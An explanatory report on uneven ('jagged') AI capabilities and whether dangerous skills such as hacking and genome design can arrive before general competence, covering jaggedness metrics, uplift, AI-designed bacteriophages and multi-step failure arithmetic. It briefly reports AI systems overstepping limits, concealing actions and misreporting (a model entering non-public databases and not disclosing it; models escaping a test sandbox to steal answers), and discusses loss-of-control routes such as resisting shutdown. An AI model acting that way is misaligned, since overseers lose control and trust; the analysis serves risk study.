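# Dangerous AI Capabilities That Arrive Before General Competence

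## Uneven capabilities and the terms needed to discuss their dangers

General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, improve faster at some tasks than at others. A system may beat specialists at one kind of work and fail at another that most people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. It matters for safety because some of the skills in which AI systems have advanced furthest, especially hacking, can be used to do serious harm. But the same systems still make mistakes on long or ordinary tasks that a harmful project may also require.

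Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows the contrast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

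The model was less reliable at checking its own facts. Anthropic's system card for the model, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, describes a session in which a user asked for a tutorial on adapting some software to a different chip. The user caught four factual errors, twice asked for a fact-check, and still found errors afterwards. One round of checking revealed that the model had invented a function. Another user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model answered yes, then changed its answer to no because of an outdated passage of documentation. It found that its first answer had been right only after the user told it to run a test.

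These two kinds of evidence are not equally strong. The 73% is a success rate over a fixed set of puzzles. Anthropic chose its examples, from several versions of the model, to illustrate where it falls short of human researchers, so they do not show how often it fails. Anthropic's technical staff also estimated that the model raised their productivity about fourfold, which suggests it is useful for ordinary work. Still, the company called such failures a recurring theme in its models. It had several people working on them full-time for months, and it doubted that better elicitation (the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that draw out a model's best performance) would generally fix them.

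Later models also do badly at some tasks. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Surge AI built and ran the test itself and set the pass mark at 95%, so the figures suggest that the work is hard for these systems but don't measure how useful they are to an accountant.

### Measuring jaggedness

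The terms for uneven AI capabilities are recent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* traces the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made them worse at others that looked similar. A footnote in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

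A capability profile is the pattern of a system's strengths and weaknesses across many tasks, usually compared with human performance. The capability floor is the level the system reaches on all of those tasks, including its weakest. A capability spike is a narrow area in which the system performs far above its general level. Jaggedness is how far the profile departs from the human pattern, so a system with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth, even though people are uneven too.

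In January 2026 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a way to put numbers on this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, begin with a list of tasks, which may consist of cognitive abilities such as memory, of practical skills such as coding, or of the uses to which people actually put the models. They then choose a human group for comparison, either ordinary adults or experts. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model sits above or below the average person in the group. They clip it at a limit C, for instance 3:

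z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Clipping keeps one wildly superhuman result from swamping the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ − z̄′)² ]

A value of 0 describes a perfectly smooth profile, whether the system is equally bad or equally excellent at everything. The index can never exceed C. Morris and colleagues calculate it for two generations of Google's Gemini model on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

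| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a mean of 0.49, and each of its two scores lies about 1.50 from that mean, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has a mean of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. The newer model is more capable on average, and its scores are more even because it gained more in visual reasoning than in mathematics. The lower of the two scores rose from one standard deviation below the human average to about half a standard deviation above it.

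Morris and colleagues point out that two tasks only illustrate the method, and adding a third can change the answer. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* tests whether models can read analogue clocks. People get 90.7% right, Gemini 3 Pro 28.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.9%. If human scores on that test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points or less, both models land on the lower limit of −3, and the index over three tasks is 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is then the more jagged model, although it looked smoother on the first two tasks.

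The choice of human group matters just as much. The AIME row compares the model with people strong enough at mathematics to sit the contest, while the visual row compares it with people in general. If the mathematics row also used ordinary adults, its score would very likely reach the ceiling of 3, which would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's index to about 2.0. Clipping also loses information, because a system three standard deviations above the experts at hacking gets the same score as one ten above them. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile.

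Capability profiles also go out of date quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on visual puzzles, but *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the test in the table. Models have improved more slowly at reading clocks. *AI Can Win a Gold Medal in Mathematics* (2026), ScienceBlog's account of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports that current systems read them correctly about half the time.

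### From spikes to dangerous capabilities

The index measures only how uneven a system is, while safety depends on which skills stand out. Superhuman chess is a spike, and chess programs have long beaten the best human players, but this endangers nobody because a lack of chess skill never kept anyone from committing fraud or poisoning people. A dangerous capability is a skill that materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to serious harm. This definition follows *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a paper by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Finding unknown flaws in widely used software is a dangerous capability, since the shortage of people who can do this limits how many systems criminals can break into.

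A capability can therefore be dangerous without being a spike. Translating as well as a competent human translator is ordinary for a language model, but it removes an obstacle for swindlers who do not speak their victims' language.

In Musheno's picture of a ladder and a gate, the gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given person or group, and the ladder is everything they bring towards it, including money, expertise, materials, access and staff. AI adds rungs to the ladder, but they may not be the ones an actor is missing. It may explain uranium enrichment well without bringing a reader any closer to a bomb, because the reader still lacks centrifuges and uranium. The same explanation may be much more useful to a state that already has both. Whether a skill is dangerous therefore depends on the actor, and above all on that actor's bottleneck skill, the step at which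 the attempt is most likely to fail.

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the tools they already have. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about one in three with the model. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol to produce a virus.

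That gap is why a separate term is needed. End-to-end capability is the ability to carry out a harmful task from start to finish, rather than only single steps of it. A program has it if, for example, it can enter a company's network, move from machine to machine and take the customer records without help, but not if it can only crack one puzzle. Testers check for this capability on a cyber range, a simulated network where a multi-step attack can run safely. There is a similar gap between single steps and whole tasks in harmless work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, gives AI agents complete freelance projects. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) reports that the best agents produce passable work about a fifth of the time, up from 2.5% a year earlier.

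Reliability is how consistently a system gets a given kind of task right, over repeated attempts and small changes in the request. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) takes its headline figure from the AI Index, which found that agents fail roughly one attempt in three on structured tests. Such an average doesn't show which tasks a system fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes pockets of high competence next to holes of high error, with little to warn the user which is which. Two systems may both be right nine times in ten, but if one fails at random and the other always fails on one kind of question, their users need different precautions. A better average can also lead people to take fewer precautions. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic reported that Mythos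 Preview had reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment". Anthropic's staff therefore gave the model more freedom and checked on it less often. In the rare cases when it failed, some of its actions were reckless.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled person, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50% or 80%. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that, as of February 2026, reliably finish some tasks of about half an hour. A skilled person would need the half hour, while the model may need two minutes. At a 50% horizon, the model fails half the time. Researchers use the measure as a stand-in for long-horizon autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and long periods without human help.

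Two further terms concern who does the harm. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, such as a thief using a model to write a program that steals passwords. Loss of control is harm caused by a system acting against its operators' intentions. Some writers reserve the term for the extreme case in which nobody can regain control, but smaller instances already exist. The Czech outlet Centrum.cz reported in *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení* (2026) that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI model, given five ordinary research questions, got into a research organisation's non-public databases, changed a server's settings and did not disclose this. It then answered the five questions wrongly. OpenAI published the details only in October, along with three other cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that the company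 had rated two of the new incidents critical and had taken months to discover or disclose them.

### Weakness as protection or as false comfort

Morris and colleagues describe two opposite conclusions that could be drawn from the weak parts of a capability profile, and they leave the choice between them to future research.

Morris and colleagues think that a highly jagged system arguably poses less risk of loss of control than a smooth one. Such a system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan across several fields without people to bridge the gaps, and those people are in a position to notice what it is doing and stop it. Developers already reason in a similar way. An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do what a given harm requires, and Anthropic used something close to one for Mythos Preview. It judged that the model had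 not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, chiefly because the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The botched tutorial was part of the evidence. Anthropic also considered whether narrow skills alone might speed up research dramatically and thought it unlikely. It was less confident in its overall judgement than it had been for any earlier model.

The other view is that a model's weaknesses are reassuring but don't protect anyone. An attacker who already has the skills the model lacks doesn't need the model to supply them, and if nobody has those skills, the next model may. Gemini went from below the human average to above it on visual puzzles in one generation. A weakness can even be the source of the danger. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and too little common sense to use it safely may cause an accident by following its instructions.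 Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay giant of Jewish legend that has great strength and no sense.

Both views accept the same test results. They disagree about whether someone or something outside the model can supply what it lacks, how much effort or money that would take, and how long the gap will last without that help.

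## Whether catastrophe requires general intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. If only such a system could cause a catastrophe, governments could use forecasts of its arrival to estimate how long they have to prepare. According to the report, prediction markets and models based on computing power now put the central estimate in the 2030s. The latest large expert survey it cites has a median of 2047 for a stricter milestone, machines that outperform people at every task.

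The opposing view is that some catastrophes need much less. In Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article from a publication on AI policy, the claim is that narrow expertise in one dangerous field is enough to cause a disaster. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Every catastrophic outcome has a finite list of requirements, such as knowledge, materials, access and time.
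2. For some outcomes, the list does not include broad competence.
3. People, tools or money can supply what the AI system lacks.
4. AI progress is uneven, so it will complete some lists before others.

If all four are true, an AI system could help cause a catastrophe while still doing badly at many everyday tasks.

The question of whether catastrophe requires general intelligence needs separate answers for misuse and loss of control. In cases of misuse, it hardly matters whether the AI has broad competence, because human attackers already have it. It matters much more when no human is helping, as when an AI system acts against its own operators.

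### What a catastrophe requires

Nobody disputes that the list of requirements for catastrophe is finite, but it is hard to find out what is on it for a particular actor. The ladders and gates in Musheno's August 2026 CSIS paper are one way to draw up that list. The rungs missing from an actor's ladder are the requirements the actor has yet to meet.

Few actors start with no relevant capabilities. A state may already have scientists, factories and a civilian nuclear programme, while a criminal group may have money but no scientists. AI can add to an actor's capabilities by writing code, translating, planning or working out why something failed. Musheno also stresses that the height of a gate, the point where the harm becomes feasible, shows only how hard the harm is for that actor to bring about, so a terrible outcome can have a low gate.

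His paper covers several kinds of harm, and the missing rungs differ a great deal between them.

| Harm | What AI can add | What the actor must still find |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding flaws, exploiting them, moving between systems | In some cases, little beyond an objective and computing power |
| Biological attack | Laboratory guidance, troubleshooting, help with genome design | Materials, a laboratory, practical technique, repeated testing |
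| Nuclear weapon | Help with technical analysis, simulation and procurement | Enriched uranium, precision manufacturing, specialised facilities |
| Political manipulation | Propaganda in large quantities | An audience that trusts the source, and a platform |

Presenting the requirements as a ladder makes them look more orderly than they are. A real project may have several routes to the same end, and one step may be far harder than the rest. Anyone who has not tried a step may also badly underestimate what it involves. "Design a working virus" looks like a single item on a list, but King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, point out that a single mutation can make even the simplest genome nonviable.

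*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts write a detailed narrative of how an AI system leads to a catastrophe. A group of experienced forecasters then estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how large the losses would be. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but a complete narrative lets the forecasters see which step looks implausible.

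The size of the outcome also changes the list. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish a severe but recoverable disaster from human extinction, and argue that every step between the two needs its own evidence. People live in many places and under many conditions, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why none of them would survive or recover. Evidence that a model could help someone start an epidemic is far from enough to show this. The four premises are much easier to defend for events that kill thousands of people than for extinction, and the rest of this section is about the smaller events unless it mentions extinction.

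### Models that know only biology

Genome language models are a better test than chatbots of whether an AI needs broad competence to be dangerous, because chatbots are fairly general systems. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's underlying model learns patterns in text, but it cannot plan a project, hold a conversation or order supplies.

King and colleagues used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was ΦX174, which infects *E. coli*. Its genome is small and in 1977 became the first DNA genome to be sequenced, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. Biologists know it so well that the team could judge how novel each design was.

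The models generated thousands of candidate sequences, and the researchers chose nearly 300 to build. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team synthesised and assembled 285, and 16 of these produced viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria. Some of the 16 outcompeted the natural virus, and a mixture of them killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to it. King and colleagues confirmed with an electron microscope that one design uses a DNA-packaging protein from a distant branch of evolution, so the models had done more than make small changes to the template.

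A system with no general competence had therefore done something biologists had not managed with AI before. Most earlier biological design had dealt with single genes or small gene circuits.

The experiment still depended on people at nearly every stage. CSIS says it required expert researchers, specially adapted models, software to filter the candidates, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Musheno concludes that it would be hard to argue from this that a malicious novice will soon be able to make a biological weapon. He is less reassuring about a well-resourced laboratory or a technically capable insider, because these already have most of what the AI lacked. The study supports the claim that a narrow system can supply a scarce skill, but it provides much less evidence about harm, because the models performed only one step and a team of specialists did the rest.

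These viruses also do not infect people. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that the model then performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. That is encouraging, but other developers could decide differently. Success with a small and thoroughly studied virus also does not show that the same approach would work with other viruses. *From prompts to genomes* centers on the distinction between fluency, meaning a sequence that looks like a plausible genome, and feasibility, meaning one that works in a living host. Feasibility depends on replication, regulation, packaging and the host itself, and a sequence model represents these only indirectly.

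So the second premise still holds for single contributions. No system without broad competence has carried out a whole biological project, and the phage study gives no reason to expect that one will. Whether this limit matters depends on how easily a person can do the rest of the work.

### What people, tools and money can supply

Morris and colleagues doubt whether a very uneven system could carry out a complicated plan alone. This is a good objection to scenarios in which the model acts unaided, but it has less force in cases of misuse, because a human team can combine the skills needed. In the phage study, the researchers decided what to design, which candidates to keep and what to do when something failed.

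A malicious group would have to do this work too, and many groups are not good at it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained chemists, but the attack killed fewer than 20 people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses the cult as an example and argues that a similar group with AI assistance could do far more damage. The case can also support the opposite conclusion. If Aum failed because it lacked expert advice, AI might have helped a great deal, but if it failed through haste and poor organisation, better advice might have changed little.

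*Dark Speculation* quotes Holden Karnofsky's reason for expecting change. If a future model could do the job of an expert in chemical or biological weapons, any individual with access to it would in effect have an expert adviser. In premise 3 the human supplies what the machine lacks, and here the roles are reversed. The argument works either way, as long as the human and the model together have everything on the list.

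Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian are more sceptical. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, they expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups work under pressure, with little time and money, and experiments expose them to surveillance and infiltration. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026) reports their finding that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles account for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade. Because these simple weapons work, a group that has them gains little from a difficult biology project.

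The record after the attacks of 11 September 2001 supports the same conclusion. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, terrorists then only experimented with crude weapons of mass destruction, which killed few people. The article nevertheless predicts that AI and synthetic biology will change this, partly because the warnings now come from the AI industry's leaders rather than politicians. That reason is weak because company leaders, though they know their products, have commercial and political interests in how powerful those products appear. A better reason is that many terrorists are well educated and may need only a little help.

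The evidence so far is that armed groups do use AI to fill gaps in their abilities. A researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram found that they had used leading chatbots since 2023 to improve their operations. No such case has reached the scale of a catastrophe, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* acknowledges. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges, with moderate confidence, that AI-assisted planning will probably make catastrophic terrorism more likely to succeed. It has low confidence that AI will help groups to coordinate, which is what a disorganised group would most need help with.

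Advice cannot replace physical materials such as enriched uranium, which a private buyer cannot simply purchase. Premise 3 is therefore false for a lone person who wants a nuclear weapon, though it may hold for some states. Musheno cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could lower technical knowledge barriers for countries that already have scientific staff, industry or a civilian nuclear programme. It might also make a secret programme harder to detect.

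Biology lies between hacking and nuclear weapons. Commercial firms make DNA to order, so a project can buy part of what it needs. Some firms check orders for dangerous sequences, which gives them a chance to stop an attack. Xinhua reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University responded to the phage study by calling on governments to make such checks compulsory. The American health department issued a screening framework in 2023, and its update, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

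AI may also complicate the checks. Screening software can compare an order with a database of known threats, but a newly designed sequence may have no close relative in any database. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* cautions that the phage experiment does not establish that current screening would miss a dangerous design, but the experiment does give a reason to test whether it would.

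### The "normal technology" objection

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that discussions of this kind focus on a system's capability when they should focus on its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they claim that limited permissions, monitoring, secure infrastructure and the ordinary caution of organisations that buy new technology can stop capability from turning into dangerous power.

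Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to misuse with the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. An attacker might use AI to read social media profiles, choose targets at a company and write a personal message to each. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and the model has no information about that. When it receives a request for a persuasive email, it has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that efforts to make models refuse harmful requests will always be fragile. They would rely mainly on defences at later stages of an attack, such as email filters, secure browsers and, for biology, controls on purchases and screening of orders.

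This is a serious objection to treating an impressive test result as proof of danger, but it does not refute the four premises. In the phishing attack, no step requires general intelligence and a person supplies the plan, as premises 2 and 3 describe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the requirements include getting past the target's defences, and that people can introduce further requirements. The practical question is whether they do so fast enough, and the unfinished screening framework suggests they may not.

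Hacking is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, because a system that can break into computers can obtain power that nobody gave it. They expect a system to prove itself in less critical settings long before anyone grants it access to consequential decisions. But in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal security tests had escaped their isolated environment. The models exploited an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Musheno describes the models as having climbed much of the cyber ladder by themselves.

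The same incident also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm about technology note in the Breakthrough Journal that OpenAI had disabled its standard safeguards for the test, given the models virtually unlimited computing budgets, set them impossible tasks and confined them poorly. Much of the models' power came from the company, so better practice would have prevented a lot of the damage. But the models did use the access they had to gain more, and the gap between capability and power is narrower on a computer network than in a laboratory.

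A person can doubt every story about a machine takeover and still accept the argument that misuse of AI is dangerous. The two Breakthrough Journal writers give little credence to the idea that AI may soon act on its own motivations, and they think the debate has focused far too much on human extinction. They nonetheless write that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage" when governments, criminals or other groups use it. To show why extinction is the wrong standard, they cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because the world has too few working warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. Narayanan and Kapoor also name terrorism and cyberwarfare among the uses of AI that concern them.

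### Which requirements AI meets first

Premise 4 needs less support than it seems to. Even if AI improved at the same rate in every field, it would acquire a short list of abilities before a long one. Because AI progress is jagged, the order may also surprise people, since AI may master some tasks that take a person years to learn before it masters some that people find easy.

Cyberattacks are the clearest example so far. Musheno gives two reasons. The whole operation takes place on computers, where a model can act directly on code and networks, and models are easy to train on such tasks because it is easy to check whether code works. In biology, a model has to wait for somebody to do an experiment, and in nuclear work, for somebody to build a plant. AISI estimated in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete by themselves was doubling every few months.

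A prediction in Transformer is that the first AI risks to affect whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The best hacking models do not fit this description very well. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview useful across much of their work, even though it failed at long research tasks. The evidence favours a weaker version, in which dangerous skill in one field arrives before reliable competence in all of them. The difference matters for policy because, if dangerous systems were mediocre at everything else, regulators would have to look for them among obscure specialised models as well as famous general ones. Genome models suggest that they may have to do so.

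### Why loss of control may need more breadth

A person who misuses AI brings judgement, money, physical presence and the ability to change plans. A system acting against its operators has to do without these or get them from someone. This is why the article in Transformer treats loss of control as a danger that depends on AGI, even though it argues that narrow skill is enough for biological and cyber harm.

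Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar but more careful position. For catastrophes that an AI system causes by itself, they consider the system's capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, and the weakness of the safeguards around it. They note that people can also cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. They agree that some loss-of-control scenarios depend on abilities far beyond those of current systems, but they reject the general claim that only a superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at everything, could be a serious danger.

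They give two reasons. Operators may grant a system tools, data and authority that it could never have obtained on its own, which can make it far more consequential without any change to the model. People may also come to depend on it. If a hospital network or a payment system relies on a mediocre AI program and has no replacement, its managers may find the program very hard to switch off, even though they have the right to do so. In both cases people supply the missing requirements without intending harm.

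This suggests that premise 3 can also apply to loss of control, in a weaker form. An attacker works to make up for what a model cannot do, whereas careless operators do so only where it makes the system more useful or convenient. They are unlikely to help it hide, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. A system that caused a lasting loss of control would probably have to do most of that unaided, which takes broad competence. A system would not need to do so to cause a damaging incident, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows.

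### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Belfer Center apply similar reasoning to terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a project has already failed and ask what caused the failure. The group uses this method to examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could lead to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper, published on 15 October 2026, includes nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

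In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper explained that the group counts a terrorist incident as a major event if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI, some of which use similar figures to define a critical incident or risk. The definition depends entirely on the harm, regardless of how broad the AI system's abilities are.

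Casper expects the first such event to involve either a closed-weight model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a developer that keeps them private can filter requests and monitor users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor how people use it, and users can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. On this account, where the first attack comes from depends more on a model's safeguards than on the range of things it can do.

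He said current trends suggest credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is most confident about hacking. He thinks models not much stronger than Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might be enough for large attacks on infrastructure or companies. Open-weight models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones, so he expects one with similar hacking skills by around Christmas 2026. He is much less sure about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers have published less on them and no major incident has happened.

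Some of these forecasts are easier to test than others. Anyone can check by early 2027 whether an open-weight model has reached that level. Casper's remark that "something's eventually going to happen" has no date, so it can't be refuted. A range that starts now and ends in a year or two is more useful, although after two uneventful years people would still argue about whether the risk had been credible. Even so, a warning of danger within months is very different from an expert median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at everything, and planners who wait for general intelligence would miss the period that worries Casper.

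The choice of cyber, biological and chemical attacks is open to question too. AI companies and government institutes already do most of their testing in these areas. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) advises AI companies to give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism. Attackers with guns, bombs and vehicles have killed more than 50 people at a time without any AI, so an event of that size already has few requirements. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them.

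A conventional attack with such a plan behind it could pass the threshold of 50 deaths and still fall outside the pre-mortem's predictions. It would also be hard to classify, because investigators would have to work out what the attackers could have done without the chatbot. If the attack was simple, they might have been able to do almost all of it.

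## Why the last missing skill can raise risk sharply

An attacker or an AI system may succeed at a step on some tries and fail on others, so each step is better described by a probability than as met or missing. If an attempt requires every step, one very unlikely step makes the whole attempt unlikely to succeed. Progress on that step can make a nearly hopeless attempt plausible, while the same progress on another step changes the odds very little.

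### A chain of ten steps

Suppose a task has n steps and fails if any of them fails. Suppose also that the steps are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the odds on another. If step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the whole task succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A ten-step task might have nine steps that each succeed 95% of the time and one that succeeds 2% of the time. All nine strong steps succeed in 63% of attempts (0.95⁹), so the whole task succeeds in 1.3% (0.63 × 0.02), or about one attempt in 79. If the weak step improves to 50% and nothing else changes, the whole task succeeds 32% of the time, 25 times as often.

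Raising one of the strong steps from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the total only from 1.26% to 1.31%. Even if all nine strong steps became perfect, the task would succeed only 2% of the time, because the weak step would still fail the other 98%. In general, a small gain on step i raises the total by that gain times P/pᵢ. This multiplier is 0.63 for the weak step and 0.013 for a strong one, so improving the weak step by a percentage point raises the total almost fifty times as much as improving a strong step by the same amount.

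The success rate of the whole task is the weak step's success rate multiplied by those of all the other steps, so the order of progress matters. If the other nine steps each worked only half the time, the same improvement from 0.02 to 0.5 would raise the whole task's success rate from 0.004% to 0.1%, a 25-fold gain that hardly anyone would notice. A skill adds the most risk when it arrives last. Years of progress on the other steps may leave the success rate close to zero while steadily increasing how much the missing skill would add to it.

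### The O-ring model

Economists have used this arithmetic for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production processes in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Leaving out capital, expected output in the model is

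y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake, and q is a worker's skill, measured as the share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. Kremer showed that a more skilled worker at one task is worth more when the workers at all the other tasks are also skilled. Firms with skilled staff therefore offer the highest wages to skilled workers, and small differences in skill lead to large differences in output. The same result implies that an AI system with one scarce skill adds most to a dangerous project when the group is already competent at everything else.

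Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to machines. In their version, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so each task a machine takes over leaves more time for the others. They find that decisions to automate come in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. They also conclude that the average share of tasks a machine can do is a poor guide to the effects of automation, which depend on where the bottlenecks are.

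Some jumps happen because checking AI's work takes effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which a person checks only the last of several consecutive AI steps. Adding a step to the run avoids a separate check but lowers the chance that the whole run succeeds. A small improvement in AI may therefore change nothing until quality crosses a threshold, when the firm hands over a longer run of steps at once. In the paper's data on business processes and occupations, AI performs neighbouring steps together far more often than chance would produce. This fits the model, but the data show where firms use AI, not whether that use changed suddenly. For the occupations, a language model also put the tasks in order.

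These economists write about firms, but a criminal who has to check every step of an attack also has limited time. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a blog post, gives an even simpler model, in which each task goes to the human or the AI, whichever is better at it, and output is the product of those best scores. The AI's weakness at one step then doesn't reduce output if a person can do that step well.

### Task length and half-life

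In the chain model, the chance of finishing a task also depends on the number of steps. If every step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of finishing falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 98%, this takes about 34 steps, so doubling the failure rate roughly halves the length of task that can be finished half the time. The chance of finishing can rise quickly even when no single step is weaker than the others. On a 69-step task, cutting the failure rate per step from 5% to 1% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 50%.

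Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a similar idea on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI systems. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would take. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so by this rule it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

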